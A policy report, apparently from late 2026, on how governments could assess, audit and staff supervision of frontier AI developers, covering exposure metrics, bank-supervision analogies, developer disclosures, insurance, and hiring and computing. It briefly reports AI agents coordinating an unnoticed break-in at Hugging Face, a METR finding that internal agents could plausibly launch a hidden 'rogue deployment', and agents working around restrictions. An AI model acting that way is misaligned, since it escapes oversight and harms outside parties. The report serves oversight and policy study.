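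6. **Follow-up.** The investigator would have needed the right to come back, perhaps after six months, and test the remedies. OpenAI says that its internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board are reviewing them. An outsider could stage a harmless incident and time how long staff take to stop it. An outsider could also examine OpenAI's preliminary finding that agents became over 100 times less likely to break into other systems when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers get. OpenAI's report attributes this result to the ChatGPT setup in one place and to that of Codex, its coding tool, in another.

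## How to assess one company's exposure to AI risk

The remedies that OpenAI promised after the Hugging Face incident deal with one kind of failure at one company. A government also has to decide which developers to watch most closely. An exposure assessment is meant to inform that decision by giving some idea of what each developer could do next, including things that no AI company has done before.

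### Three meanings of exposure

"Exposure" can refer to three different amounts of damage, and a company can have a lot of one and very little of another.

- Harm to others is the damage a company's systems could do to people outside it, whether or not they are customers. Brundage and colleagues sort the causes into four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction.
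- Own losses are what the company itself would pay or forfeit, for example in lawsuits, fines and cancelled contracts.
- Dependence is the damage to everyone who relies on the company if its product stops working or the company goes bankrupt.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' copyright claims, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study by the think tank CSIS. The settlement was a very large loss for the company, but it provides almost no evidence about whether its models are dangerous.

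In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. Its customers lost far more than it did. CSIS thinks a defect in a widely used AI model could spread in the same way, because thousands of unrelated businesses use the same few models.

A lab with 40 staff and $5 million in the bank might publish the weights of a model that is good at hacking. The harm to others could be enormous, but the lab can't lose much more than its $5 million. Dependence on the lab is low too, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them after it closes.

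Contracts can also shift losses from one party to another without reducing them. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to each customer to what that customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under those terms, a clinic that pays $20,000 a year and loses $3 million because of a bad answer can recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI. Several developers cover their customers against copyright claims, but not against claims over injuries, discrimination or cyberattacks. An assessor who read only the developer's accounts would conclude that the risk was small, because most of the loss would fall on customers.

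### Calculating expected loss

The basic calculation multiplies the yearly probability of each kind of event (*p*) by its cost (*s*) and adds up the results:

expected loss = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + *p*₃*s*₃ + …

For events that happen several times a year, the expected number of events replaces the probability.

A hypothetical developer has ten small incidents a year, each costing $1 million, and a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion catastrophe. Its expected annual loss is $60 million, with $10 million from the small incidents and $50 million from the possible catastrophe. But nobody can know that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%. If it could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, the catastrophe contributes between $5 million and $500 million to the expected loss.

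The catastrophe accounts for most of the expected loss because it is 10,000 times rarer than a small incident but 50,000 times more expensive. Eliminating every small incident would give the developer a clean public record but reduce its expected loss by only a sixth. A clean record also provides little evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. A company with a 0.1% chance of one each year has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a company with a 1% yearly chance still has a 90% chance.

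#### Adjusting for safeguards

The assessor has to estimate how much safeguards reduce the probability or cost of a catastrophe. Suppose that without safeguards the invented developer would cause the catastrophe in one year out of ten. It has a filter and a monitor, and each misses one dangerous case in ten. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same case one time in a hundred, and the yearly chance of catastrophe falls to 0.1%. If they always fail together, perhaps because both rely on the same AI model, the chance is 1%, and the expected yearly cost is $500 million instead of $50 million. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this difference, so an assessor with limited time should probably spend it looking for weaknesses that the safeguards share.

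#### The trouble with a single score

The developer may bear only part of the $60 million. If it has only $10 billion, the catastrophe can't cost it more than that, so its own expected loss from the catastrophe is at most $10 million a year. Victims and taxpayers bear the other $40 million of the catastrophe's expected cost. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof" because damage beyond what it can pay costs it nothing, so it has no further financial reason to be careful.

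A second company could have the same $60 million score because it has 60 small incidents a year, with no realistic way to cause a catastrophe. That company needs better quality control, while the first may need a regulator on site. A government that ranked companies by score would treat the two alike. Separate estimates of harm to others, the company's own losses and dependence would be more informative, each with a range and a description of the event that contributes most to it.

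### How bank supervisors judge a bank

Bank supervisors have a similar problem, since most banks look healthy until shortly before they fail. Supervisors don't rely on a single calculation to solve it.

The largest American banks have resident examiners, government staff who work on a single bank full-time and often have desks there. They read internal reports, question managers and formally notify the bank of problems it is supposed to fix. Supervisors also give each bank confidential ratings from 1 (best) to 5 for its capital, loan quality, management, earnings, access to cash and sensitivity to market prices. A poor rating can raise the bank's insurance premiums and stop it from buying other banks.

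Stress tests make companies easier to compare. The Federal Reserve tests all the large banks against the same hypothetical recession, collects data from them in the same format, and estimates their losses with its own models. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold.

An AI supervisor could use this idea without estimating probabilities. It could ask every developer what would happen if a thief copied its best internal model tonight, if a thousand of its agents began working around their restrictions, or if its service went down for a week. It could then run drills for some of these events and compare how long each company took to notice and whether the person on duty had the authority to shut anything down.

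#### Guidance on models

In 2011, American supervisors issued guidance on the risks of the mathematical models banks use to price loans and detect fraud. They asked banks to keep a list of their models, have each model tested by people who hadn't built it, and keep checking that it worked. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced this guidance, which looks like a ready-made template for AI, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

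The new version excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of those regulators. The guidance isn't enforceable, and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI. Until they do more, bankers have to work out the risks of AI agents for themselves, as American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out.

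#### Suppliers that many banks share

The EU supervises some of the technology companies that its banks depend on. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts. Regulators use these registers to find suppliers that would be hard to replace and whose failure would affect many firms at once. They can demand information from those suppliers, inspect their premises and recommend changes. The first list of these suppliers, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

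These registers are a good way to measure dependence because they can show, for example, that forty banks rely on the same AI model, some of them through another supplier. But they cover only the financial industry. To find out how many hospitals or water companies would be disrupted if an AI developer went offline, a government would need similar registers from them.

#### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, although its examiners already knew about many of its problems. It had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large to be fully insured, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March they withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed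 the bank the next day.

The other tools didn't help much either. In August 2022 supervisors rated the bank's governance deficient but its capital and liquidity acceptable, and seven months later it ran out of cash. It had grown so quickly that it would not have faced the Federal Reserve's stress test until 2024. Even then it might have passed, because the main scenarios at the time were recessions in which interest rates fell. The bank had also changed an assumption in its own risk model about how long customers would leave their deposits in place, which lowered its calculated risk without changing its actual bonds or deposits.

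The examiners' main difficulty was getting the bank to act. They spent months gathering evidence for stronger measures, and the bank failed before they had finished. Similarly, OpenAI's staff had an early alert about the hacking test and let it continue. An AI supervisor's findings should therefore come with deadlines and automatic consequences. For instance, if a developer hasn't fixed a serious containment problem within 30 days, it could be required to stop the affected tests until it does.

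One failed bank is weak evidence that supervision doesn't work in general. Supervisory findings are confidential, so outsiders can't count the banks that fixed the problems supervisors found and survived.

A bigger difficulty with the analogy is that bank supervisors mostly deal with a bank's own losses and other people's dependence on it. They make banks hold capital so that shareholders absorb the losses and depositors get their money back. Capital could help an AI company compensate its victims, but it can't recover stolen model weights or stop an epidemic. Even the most dangerous developer in the country could be very profitable and pass every financial test.

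### What exists for AI companies

Governments have several partial sources of information about a frontier AI developer, most of them written by the developer. They don't yet have anything like the file a bank supervisor keeps on a bank.

| Source | Type of exposure | Who writes it | Who can read it | Can readers compare companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Harm to others, from AI agents inside the company | Outside researchers | Anyone | Partly, for four companies |
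| Internal-use summaries for California | Harm to others, if catastrophic | The developer | State officials | Hardly, since each developer picks its method |
| Model reports under the EU code | Harm to others, one model at a time | The developer | The AI Office, with summaries for the public | Partly, since topics match but thresholds differ |
| Insurance terms | Own losses, up to a limit | The insurer | Usually only the insurer and the customer | Rarely |
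| Share prospectus | Own losses | The developer | Anyone | In words, but seldom in numbers |

None of them measures dependence, though a prospectus may contain useful clues, such as how much revenue comes from a few large customers.

#### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 comes closest to an independent comparison. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researchers had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used those models. They studied what the models could do, whether the models behaved as intended, and how well the companies monitored them. METR carried out the exercise in February and March, and takes no payment for such work.

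The report found it plausible that the companies' own agents could have launched a very small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge, and that they had a motive to do so. The conclusion doesn't cover how long agents could keep one going or how much damage they could do. The Hugging Face attack two months later gives the conclusion some support, since hundreds of agents coordinated a break-in that OpenAI's staff hadn't noticed.

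For a regulator, the report's main weakness is that this conclusion describes the four companies as a group, so it doesn't identify which one a supervisor should visit first. Participation was voluntary, and other frontier developers, such as xAI, were not among the four. The report also concerns harm from the companies' own agents, so a company could do well in it and still have poor defences against customers who want to build a weapon.

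METR has since proposed a more regular arrangement, in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Developers would work with it to produce evidence on three subjects:

- the incidents a company has had internally, and whether its training may be hiding signs of worse behaviour
- whether its agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them
- how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

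How quickly a company's models improve matters because faster improvement leaves the company less time to adapt its safeguards and makes any assessment of it go out of date sooner.

#### Reviews of one company's own assessment

Anthropic publishes risk reports about itself, and METR has reviewed parts of the August 2026 report. An assessment like this can depend heavily on what reviewers may see and publish. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither.

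METR had much more access for a later review of the risks from using AI to automate research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. But it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's work, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of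 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but a reader would probably have assumed a figure well below two. Reporting only that a figure is below a threshold can mislead readers when the uncertainty is larger than the distance to the threshold.

The public can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. That is a legitimate worry, and METR was allowed to list the important gaps. A public body with a right to read the full version could compare its figures with those from OpenAI and Google, which no outsider can do now.

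#### Reports to California and the EU

SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from Cal OES, the state's emergency office. Lawmakers removed the underlying assessments from public disclosure and made the summaries confidential, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill.

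State officials can compare several companies' summaries, but each developer decides how to assess the risk and what to include, and the state can't test the model to check. If one company reports a low risk and another a moderate one, the second may just have looked harder. The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk, so a developer could leave out smaller failures that point to the same weakness. Three months is also a long time, given that less than two months passed between the first warning signs at OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face.

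Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice send the AI Office a safety report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time they release it. They have to cover weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and large-scale manipulation, and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Because every report covers these topics, comparison is easier than in California. But each company sets its own thresholds, so two companies can both judge their risk acceptable by different standards. A report on one model may also miss company-wide weaknesses.

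#### Insurers' terms

An insurance premium looks like the ideal measure of exposure, because an insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money. Insurers have assessed risk in other industries. CSIS notes that fire insurers founded the body that writes much of America's fire code, and car insurers have funded crash-test ratings for decades.

Many insurers are declining to quote a price for AI risk. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. W.R. Berkley, an insurer, proposed to exclude any claim that involves the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company would lose its cover even if a plaintiff only alleged that AI was used. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of policy and found cover excluded in 90 of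 the 112 combinations.

Insurers' main difficulty in covering AI risk is that they don't know which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether the safeguards it describes exist. They also fear that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once, because insurance works by spreading unrelated losses over many customers.

Frontier developers can get only limited cover. CSIS cites a press report from October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Because cover is capped, a premium would be a poor measure of catastrophic risk. If the invented developer had the same cover, its insurer would expect to pay $300,000 a year for the catastrophe (a 0.1% chance of paying $300 million), compared with a total expected cost of $50 million. The insurer would charge almost the same whether the catastrophe cost $1 billion or $50 billion. The premium also leaves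 out harm for which nobody can sue, because the insurer pays only when the company is legally liable.

Insurers may get better at assessing AI risk. Semafor compares AI insurance today with cyber insurance in the 2010s, when insurers with little historical data lost heavily, then largely adapted by raising premiums, narrowing cover and using better models. A few specialist insurers already sell AI policies, usually with limits of $25–50 million, and some examine the systems they cover. Munich Re, for example, evaluated a mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could help by requiring frontier developers to have explicit AI cover to win public contracts. A supervisor might then learn more from the questions an insurer asks a developer than from the premium it charges.

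#### Anthropic's prospectus

Companies that want to sell shares to the public must tell investors what could go wrong. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that risks take up about 30% of the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warns that misaligned models could undermine its safety research from within, that it may become less able to measure its models' alignment, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. These statements are somewhat credible because investors can sue over false or misleading ones.

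The warnings in Anthropic's filing still don't amount to an assessment. Chakravorti objects that the filing treats harms as possible costs to Anthropic and doesn't count the harm its products could do to everyone else. It mentions over-reliance on AI once, in passing, and omits the loss of workers' skills. Chakravorti, who runs a public register of AI risks and so has an interest in the idea, proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover harm to others. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Both criticisms are compatible with Nolan's account, since a warning can be alarming without any information about how likely the event is or which safeguards would stop it.

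No authority has checked the warnings in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) either. Its cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged whether the document is accurate or adequate.

The filing is much more useful for estimating the company's own losses. Mowshowitz reads it as showing about $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. A catastrophe that cost the company $50 billion would therefore use up more than a third of its cash, when its commitments to suppliers were already about six times the cash it had. A supervisor could make the same calculation for any developer that publishes accounts. Comparing companies' risk warnings is harder. A company like Google would spend a smaller share of its filing on AI because it has many other businesses, even if its models were no safer.

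### Can anyone measure this yet?

Many people doubt, with good reason, that AI risk can be quantified at all. The worst events have never happened, so there is no record from which to estimate their frequency. Insurers acknowledge this difficulty, and in a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, cited by CSIS, the answers mostly reflected opinion instead of data. Better access doesn't necessarily remove the uncertainty, since METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence on research speed.

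Severity is just as hard to estimate. CSIS lists AI-related losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. The study attributes both to the same kind of failure, which is doubtful because the settlement was about pirated books. But separating the cases properly would leave an assessor with even fewer examples of each kind.

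A made-up number can also do damage. Once a ministry writes "0.1%" in a report, others will quote it without the range, and companies will learn which assumptions lower it, much as Silicon Valley Bank did. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%. An official couldn't use that estimate to decide how often to inspect Anthropic, though it may be an honest statement of belief.

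Supervisors can still compare companies and require fixes without such numbers. Suppose two developers have equally capable models and similar customers. One lets its test agents reach the internet and reviews their transcripts once a month, while the other isolates its agents and reviews the transcripts daily. The first is riskier whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in a hundred or one in a million. Similarly, if examiners find that nobody on the night shift has the authority to stop a test, they can tell the company to fix that without estimating how likely a disaster is.

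A government can make some decisions even when its estimate of the probability spans a very wide range. Suppose a new safeguard would halve the invented developer's chance of a $50 billion catastrophe. If the safeguard costs $2 million a year, it is worth buying as long as the chance is above 0.008%. The whole range from 0.01% to 1% lies above that, so the government can require the safeguard without knowing the true figure. If it costs $20 million a year, the chance has to be above 0.08%, which falls inside the range, so more research into the probability would be worth paying for.

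Uncertainty may also be a reason for more public involvement. Stein and colleagues compared nine industries and found that public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where risks were uncertain, outsiders could get hurt, and companies' claims were expensive to verify. Frontier AI has all three features. The comparison suggests that governments haven't usually waited for precise probabilities before acting, though it doesn't prove that the public audits worked better.

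A supervisor may be unable to tell which of two developers is riskier if one has better monitoring but runs ten times as many agents. It should then report that it can't rank them instead of inventing weights. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require developers to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do, but a ranking can't determine how much. Congress faced a similar problem in 1957, when private insurers would not cover nuclear power stations at a price the utilities could pay. It had almost no record of accidents to work from, so it picked a limit on liability and had the government cover part of it. But CSIS notes that the nuclear scheme covers only about a hundred reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, while a model whose weights are public can run anywhere.

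## Staff, computing and secure facilities

Comparing developers, auditing them and investigating their incidents all require computers and staff with the right skills. The three tasks use the same six skills in different ways.

| Skill | In an audit | In an investigation | In an exposure assessment | How to get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering | Run, probe and fine-tune the model | Recreate the incident | Judge how fast the models are improving | Permanent staff |
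| Security and digital forensics | Test how well the company guards its weights | Copy logs and trace a break-in | Find out what internal agents can reach | A few permanent staff, with help from the national cyber agency |
| Domain science, such as virology | Write tests of dangerous knowledge and mark the answers | Judge how harmful an output was | Estimate the damage from misuse | Shared with defence and health laboratories |
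| Law | Turn a statute or a promise into criteria | Draft demands that survive a challenge | Read contracts and liability limits | Permanent staff, with outside lawyers for court cases |
| Audit and accounting | Sample records and compare them with claims | Check whether a set of records is complete | Work out what the company could pay | Shared with a financial supervisor or audit office |
| Interviewing | Learn how staff apply a policy | Learn why someone ignored an alert | Ask managers what they would do in a crisis | Borrowed from accident investigators |

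A public body can bring in outside experts temporarily if it knows when it will need them, such as a virologist for a model release a month away, but it needs engineers and forensic staff on the first day of an incident. Security clearance makes late hiring harder. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* makes the job conditional on a government clearance, for which candidates should normally have lived in the UK for five years. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts and agreeing contracts with them beforehand. Such a pool would help in an emergency only if its members already had their clearances.

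Public bodies also share staff. Pisonero Hernández writes in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the EU's cybersecurity agency supports the part of the European Commission that contains the AI Office. But a borrowed specialist usually needs to work with an engineer, because a good accident interviewer, for example, may not notice that an answer about a training run makes no sense.

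The right share of specialists depends on how much testing the body does itself. Stein and colleagues estimate that specialists make up 70–90% of auditing staff at the American regulators of aircraft and medical devices, which examine products directly, but at most 20% at the American regulator of credit rating agencies. These estimates are rough because some come from counting the job categories on an agency's careers page.

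### How large the bodies are

The EU AI Office had more than 140 staff before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, but most of them don't supervise developers. Two of its six units handle enforcement, one for regulation and compliance and the other for the safety of the most advanced models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts their combined staff at 71. The other units cover subjects such as robotics, health and innovation policy.

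Sources disagree slightly about the size of the safety unit, which evaluates models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had 36 people in late July. Commissioner Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that it had over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) quotes a New York Times count of about 40. Departures or different ways of counting could explain the gap.

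According to Euronews (2024), the Commission first planned to staff the EU's AI Office by recruiting 80 people from elsewhere and transferring 20 of its own staff, with no extra money in the EU's long-term budget. By May 2024 the plan was for more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. The office took about two years to reach that number.

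The UK institute is larger and more technical. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Its parent department's annual report, DSIT (2026), reports that the institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

The American center has 20–30 full-time employees and has received $30 million in total since 2024, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute. The institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, wants Congress to give the center $50–100 million a year. The $30 million is roughly consistent with the $10 million a year that the Associated Press reported.

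No American state has a comparable testing body.

| Body | Staff | Money | Pay for technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140, with 71 in the two enforcing units | €46.5 million at the start | About $55,000–120,000 in 2025, lightly taxed |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 in 2025; over 100 technical staff by 2026 | £66 million a year | Mostly £65,000–145,000 |
| US center | 20–30 | About $10 million a year | Up to $195,200, or $250,600 with bonuses |

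AI companies pay far more than government agencies do. The America First Policy Institute puts the median pay of software engineers at AI companies above $500,000, and Transformer reports that technical staff at the top companies can easily earn seven figures.

The American center's budget constrains it more than pay limits do, and pay doesn't explain why the British institute is so much larger. The institute's top salary of £145,000 is about $196,000 at the exchange rate Transformer uses, almost exactly the normal American limit. With bonuses, the center could legally pay its best people more than the institute does. But employing twenty people at $250,600 each would cost about $5 million, half the center's annual budget, before any spending on computing.

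### An estimate from other industries

In 2024 Stein and colleagues used two methods to estimate that a public body that audits advanced AI directly would need hundreds of auditing staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU.

The first approach used staffing at other regulators. For each industry, it divided the number of American officials who audit the industry by the industry's revenue in billions of dollars, then multiplied by 25, because generative AI in the United States had revenue of about $25 billion in 2024. Seven of the nine cases gave usable figures. The other two were defence contractors, for which staff data were too poor, and online platforms, which were a European case.

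| Industry | Auditing staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Scaled to $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | About 40 | 67 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | About 1,800 | 29 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 14 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | About 1,200 | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | 0.24 | Under 30 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 0.19 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Near 0 | Under 30 |

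The answers range from almost no staff to 2,000. The estimate of "hundreds" therefore assumes that AI resembles the cases in the top rows, where the possible harm is severe and a few companies dominate the market. Someone who thinks AI is more like radio equipment would estimate a few dozen at most.

Some of the inputs are guesses too. To estimate the number of aviation inspectors, the researchers took a division of 5,140 people, assumed it split its effort equally among three areas, and counted four-fifths of one area's share. The nuclear row is the least reliable. It scales up from about 36 officials in a market the study values at only $0.36 billion. That ratio would give 100 officials per billion dollars, or 2,500 for AI, which is above the study's own range.

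Revenue is also a doubtful measure of how much auditing is needed, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. At $100 billion in industry revenue, the aviation ratio would imply about 2,900 auditors, even if the same few companies released the same number of models.

Their other method avoids this problem by starting from the work. They asked 11 experts how many people each part of an audit would take for one model. Three of the experts worked at AI developers, three at regulators, two at universities and three at nonprofits that do such audits. Automated benchmark tests would take one to three people for a week. But if the risks proved serious, four kinds of test would each take 10–100 people for a month within one to three years:

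- attempts by weapons specialists to get dangerous help from the model
- attempts to draw out hidden abilities and tendencies, with full access to the model
- studies of how people behave when they use it
- studies of its wider effects on society.

Together these come to between 40 and 400 person-months per model. The range is tenfold because the tests hardly existed yet and people knew little about how much work they would take. The experts who were professional auditors also had some incentive to give high estimates.

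### A staffing sum

A simpler calculation shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose eight developers each make four major releases a year, and six people test each release for four weeks:

8 × 4 × 6 × 4 = 768 person-weeks

If a full-time employee works 44 weeks a year, that takes about 17 people. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Person-weeks | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
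| Starting case | 768 | 17 |
| Half the releases are minor and get two people for one week | 416 | 9 |
| Twelve developers with six releases each | 1,728 | 39 |
| Staff spend only half their time on tests | 768 | 35 |
| Twelve people work on each of four threats | 6,144 | 140 |

The number of staff needed depends most on the depth of the tests. Stein and colleagues think a single threat can occupy up to a dozen auditors, and the last row applies that figure to each of the four dangers that the EU's code of practice covers. If each model took 40–400 person-months, the range their experts gave, 32 releases would need roughly 130 to 1,300 people.

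The starting case of 17 staff for 32 tested releases a year is almost certainly too low. The UK institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested a little over 30 models since 2023. Its staff also do research and build the tests, but a team of 17 would still have to build its own tests or get them from elsewhere.

The average workload also understates the staff needed in busy weeks. The institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. To fit 24 person-weeks of testing into one week, a body would need 24 people for that model alone, if the work could be divided that finely. Two releases in the same week would require 48. Developers often release models close together, and a body that hires for the average will have to shorten its tests when they do.

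Investigations and supervision would require additional staff. If ten people spent 12 weeks on each of two serious incidents a year, investigations would take between five and six full-time staff. Supervision would take another 24, with three permanent examiners for each of the eight developers. Including the testers, the total would be about 47, not counting lawyers, managers or the engineers who maintain the equipment.

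The 71 people in the AI Office's enforcing units could cover this on paper, but they also deal with copyright, guidance and complaints, and their duties are growing. According to Lawfare, the EU's recent changes to its digital rules were set to make the office the sole supervisor of AI products built by the same company as the underlying model. Politis reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two units during 2027, which would bring them to roughly 110. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for 200 people in the two units.

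### Ways to get more people

**Special pay scales** have the best record so far. The UK institute adds a "technical allowance" to ordinary civil service pay. At the top level, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. The institute's technical staff has grown steadily, but slowly compared with the work needed, from about 90 in August 2025 to over 100 by the following summer. They include leaders who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

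Recruits from AI companies often own shares in their former employer, which may give them a conflict of interest. American rules can make officials sell such shares, and the America First Policy Institute counts this among the reasons experts avoid government jobs. The rules exist because someone with $2 million in a developer's shares shouldn't help decide whether to block its model. American law lets officials postpone the tax on such a sale, but they may struggle to find a buyer if the company isn't listed on a stock exchange.

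**Secondments** bring in people whose employers keep their jobs open. American agencies can borrow staff from universities and nonprofits and share the cost, and the Pentagon can also exchange staff with companies. An engineer from a frontier developer would know where to look for problems, but would go back to an employer that competes with the companies being audited. A rule against auditing the employer or its rivals would leave the engineer with almost nothing to audit. Researchers from universities are less likely to have such conflicts, at least if their laboratories don't depend on a developer's grants.

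**Fellowships** attract plenty of interest. The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, hires technologists in groups of 1,000 for one or two years, and more than 35,000 people expressed interest in its first month. Probably few of them have trained a frontier model. If clearance and training take six months, a one-year fellow has only six months left for useful work. Agencies also pay the fellows' salaries, so a center with $10 million a year can't take many. Fellows near the end of their terms need new jobs, quite possibly at companies the agency oversees.

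**Outside experts** can fill narrow gaps. The AI Office has a panel of 60 independent scientists, but Lawfare describes the supply of outsiders qualified to evaluate frontier models as even thinner than the office's own staff. The America First Policy Institute proposes a reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. It suggests trying this at the Pentagon to help the armed forces adopt AI, where the idea makes some sense. In an auditing agency, it could create conflicts of interest, because the same person could audit a developer and work for it within a year.

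**Fees on industry** would bring in money without yearly budget negotiations. Stein and colleagues recommend combining them with public funds. The EU already charges the largest online platforms for their supervision under the Digital Services Act, and the New York department that houses the state's new AI office charges banks and insurers for their supervision. An office of 200 people that cost $300,000 each would need $60 million a year, or $7.5 million from each of eight developers, which is a small amount for a company that trains frontier models. Officials may start to treat the companies as customers. A legislature can reduce this risk by setting the fee formula in law, so that no company can threaten to withhold payment during a dispute. But fees don't lift a legal limit on salaries or speed up hiring.

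Some of the EU's difficulties come from how it hires and have little to do with money. Transformer reported in 2025 that the AI Office took months to hire, so candidates accepted other jobs. It could employ only EU citizens and was under pressure to balance nationalities. The UK institute advertises that it can take people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two of the office's staff moved to the institute that year, and one of the office's early recruits had come from there, so the two bodies seem to compete for the same small group of people.

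### Computers and secure rooms

A body that examines AI models needs specialised chips if it runs the models itself. If it holds secret model weights or works with classified knowledge about weapons, it also needs rooms and networks that a foreign intelligence service can't easily get into. To test models' hacking ability, it needs an isolated network of practice targets. Its investigators need storage where nobody can alter the evidence.

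The number of chips depends on the model's size. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the body would need at least 13 of them just to load the model, and more to run it. Full fine-tuning takes several times as much memory as running the model. Repeating an experiment with hundreds of agents also takes more chips, or much more time.

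UK AISI reports priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. American agencies have plenty of money for computing, but very little of their computing power is suitable for classified work. The America First Policy Institute gives the example of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East and acquired 28 H100 chips for classified use in 2025. Its chief data officer said that, as far as the officer knew, no one else in the Defense Department had as many on classified networks. Those 28 chips could hold two copies of a one-trillion-parameter model, with little room for anything else.

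The think tank wants the government to build secure data centers with at least 100,000 such chips, perhaps within 18 months, for all the government's secret AI work. Auditors don't train frontier models, so a few hundred or a few thousand chips might be enough for most of their tests. A shared center could still serve them well if they were guaranteed computing time. Without that guarantee, an intelligence agency could displace them for the month before a release, when their results matter most.

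Equipment also needs staff to patch it, control who enters the room and monitor the network at night. An agency that holds the weights of several companies' models has to do this work at least as well as the companies do. A small agency may do better to run most tests on the developer's computers and use its own only when it can't trust the developer's results.

### When the public tester causes the incident

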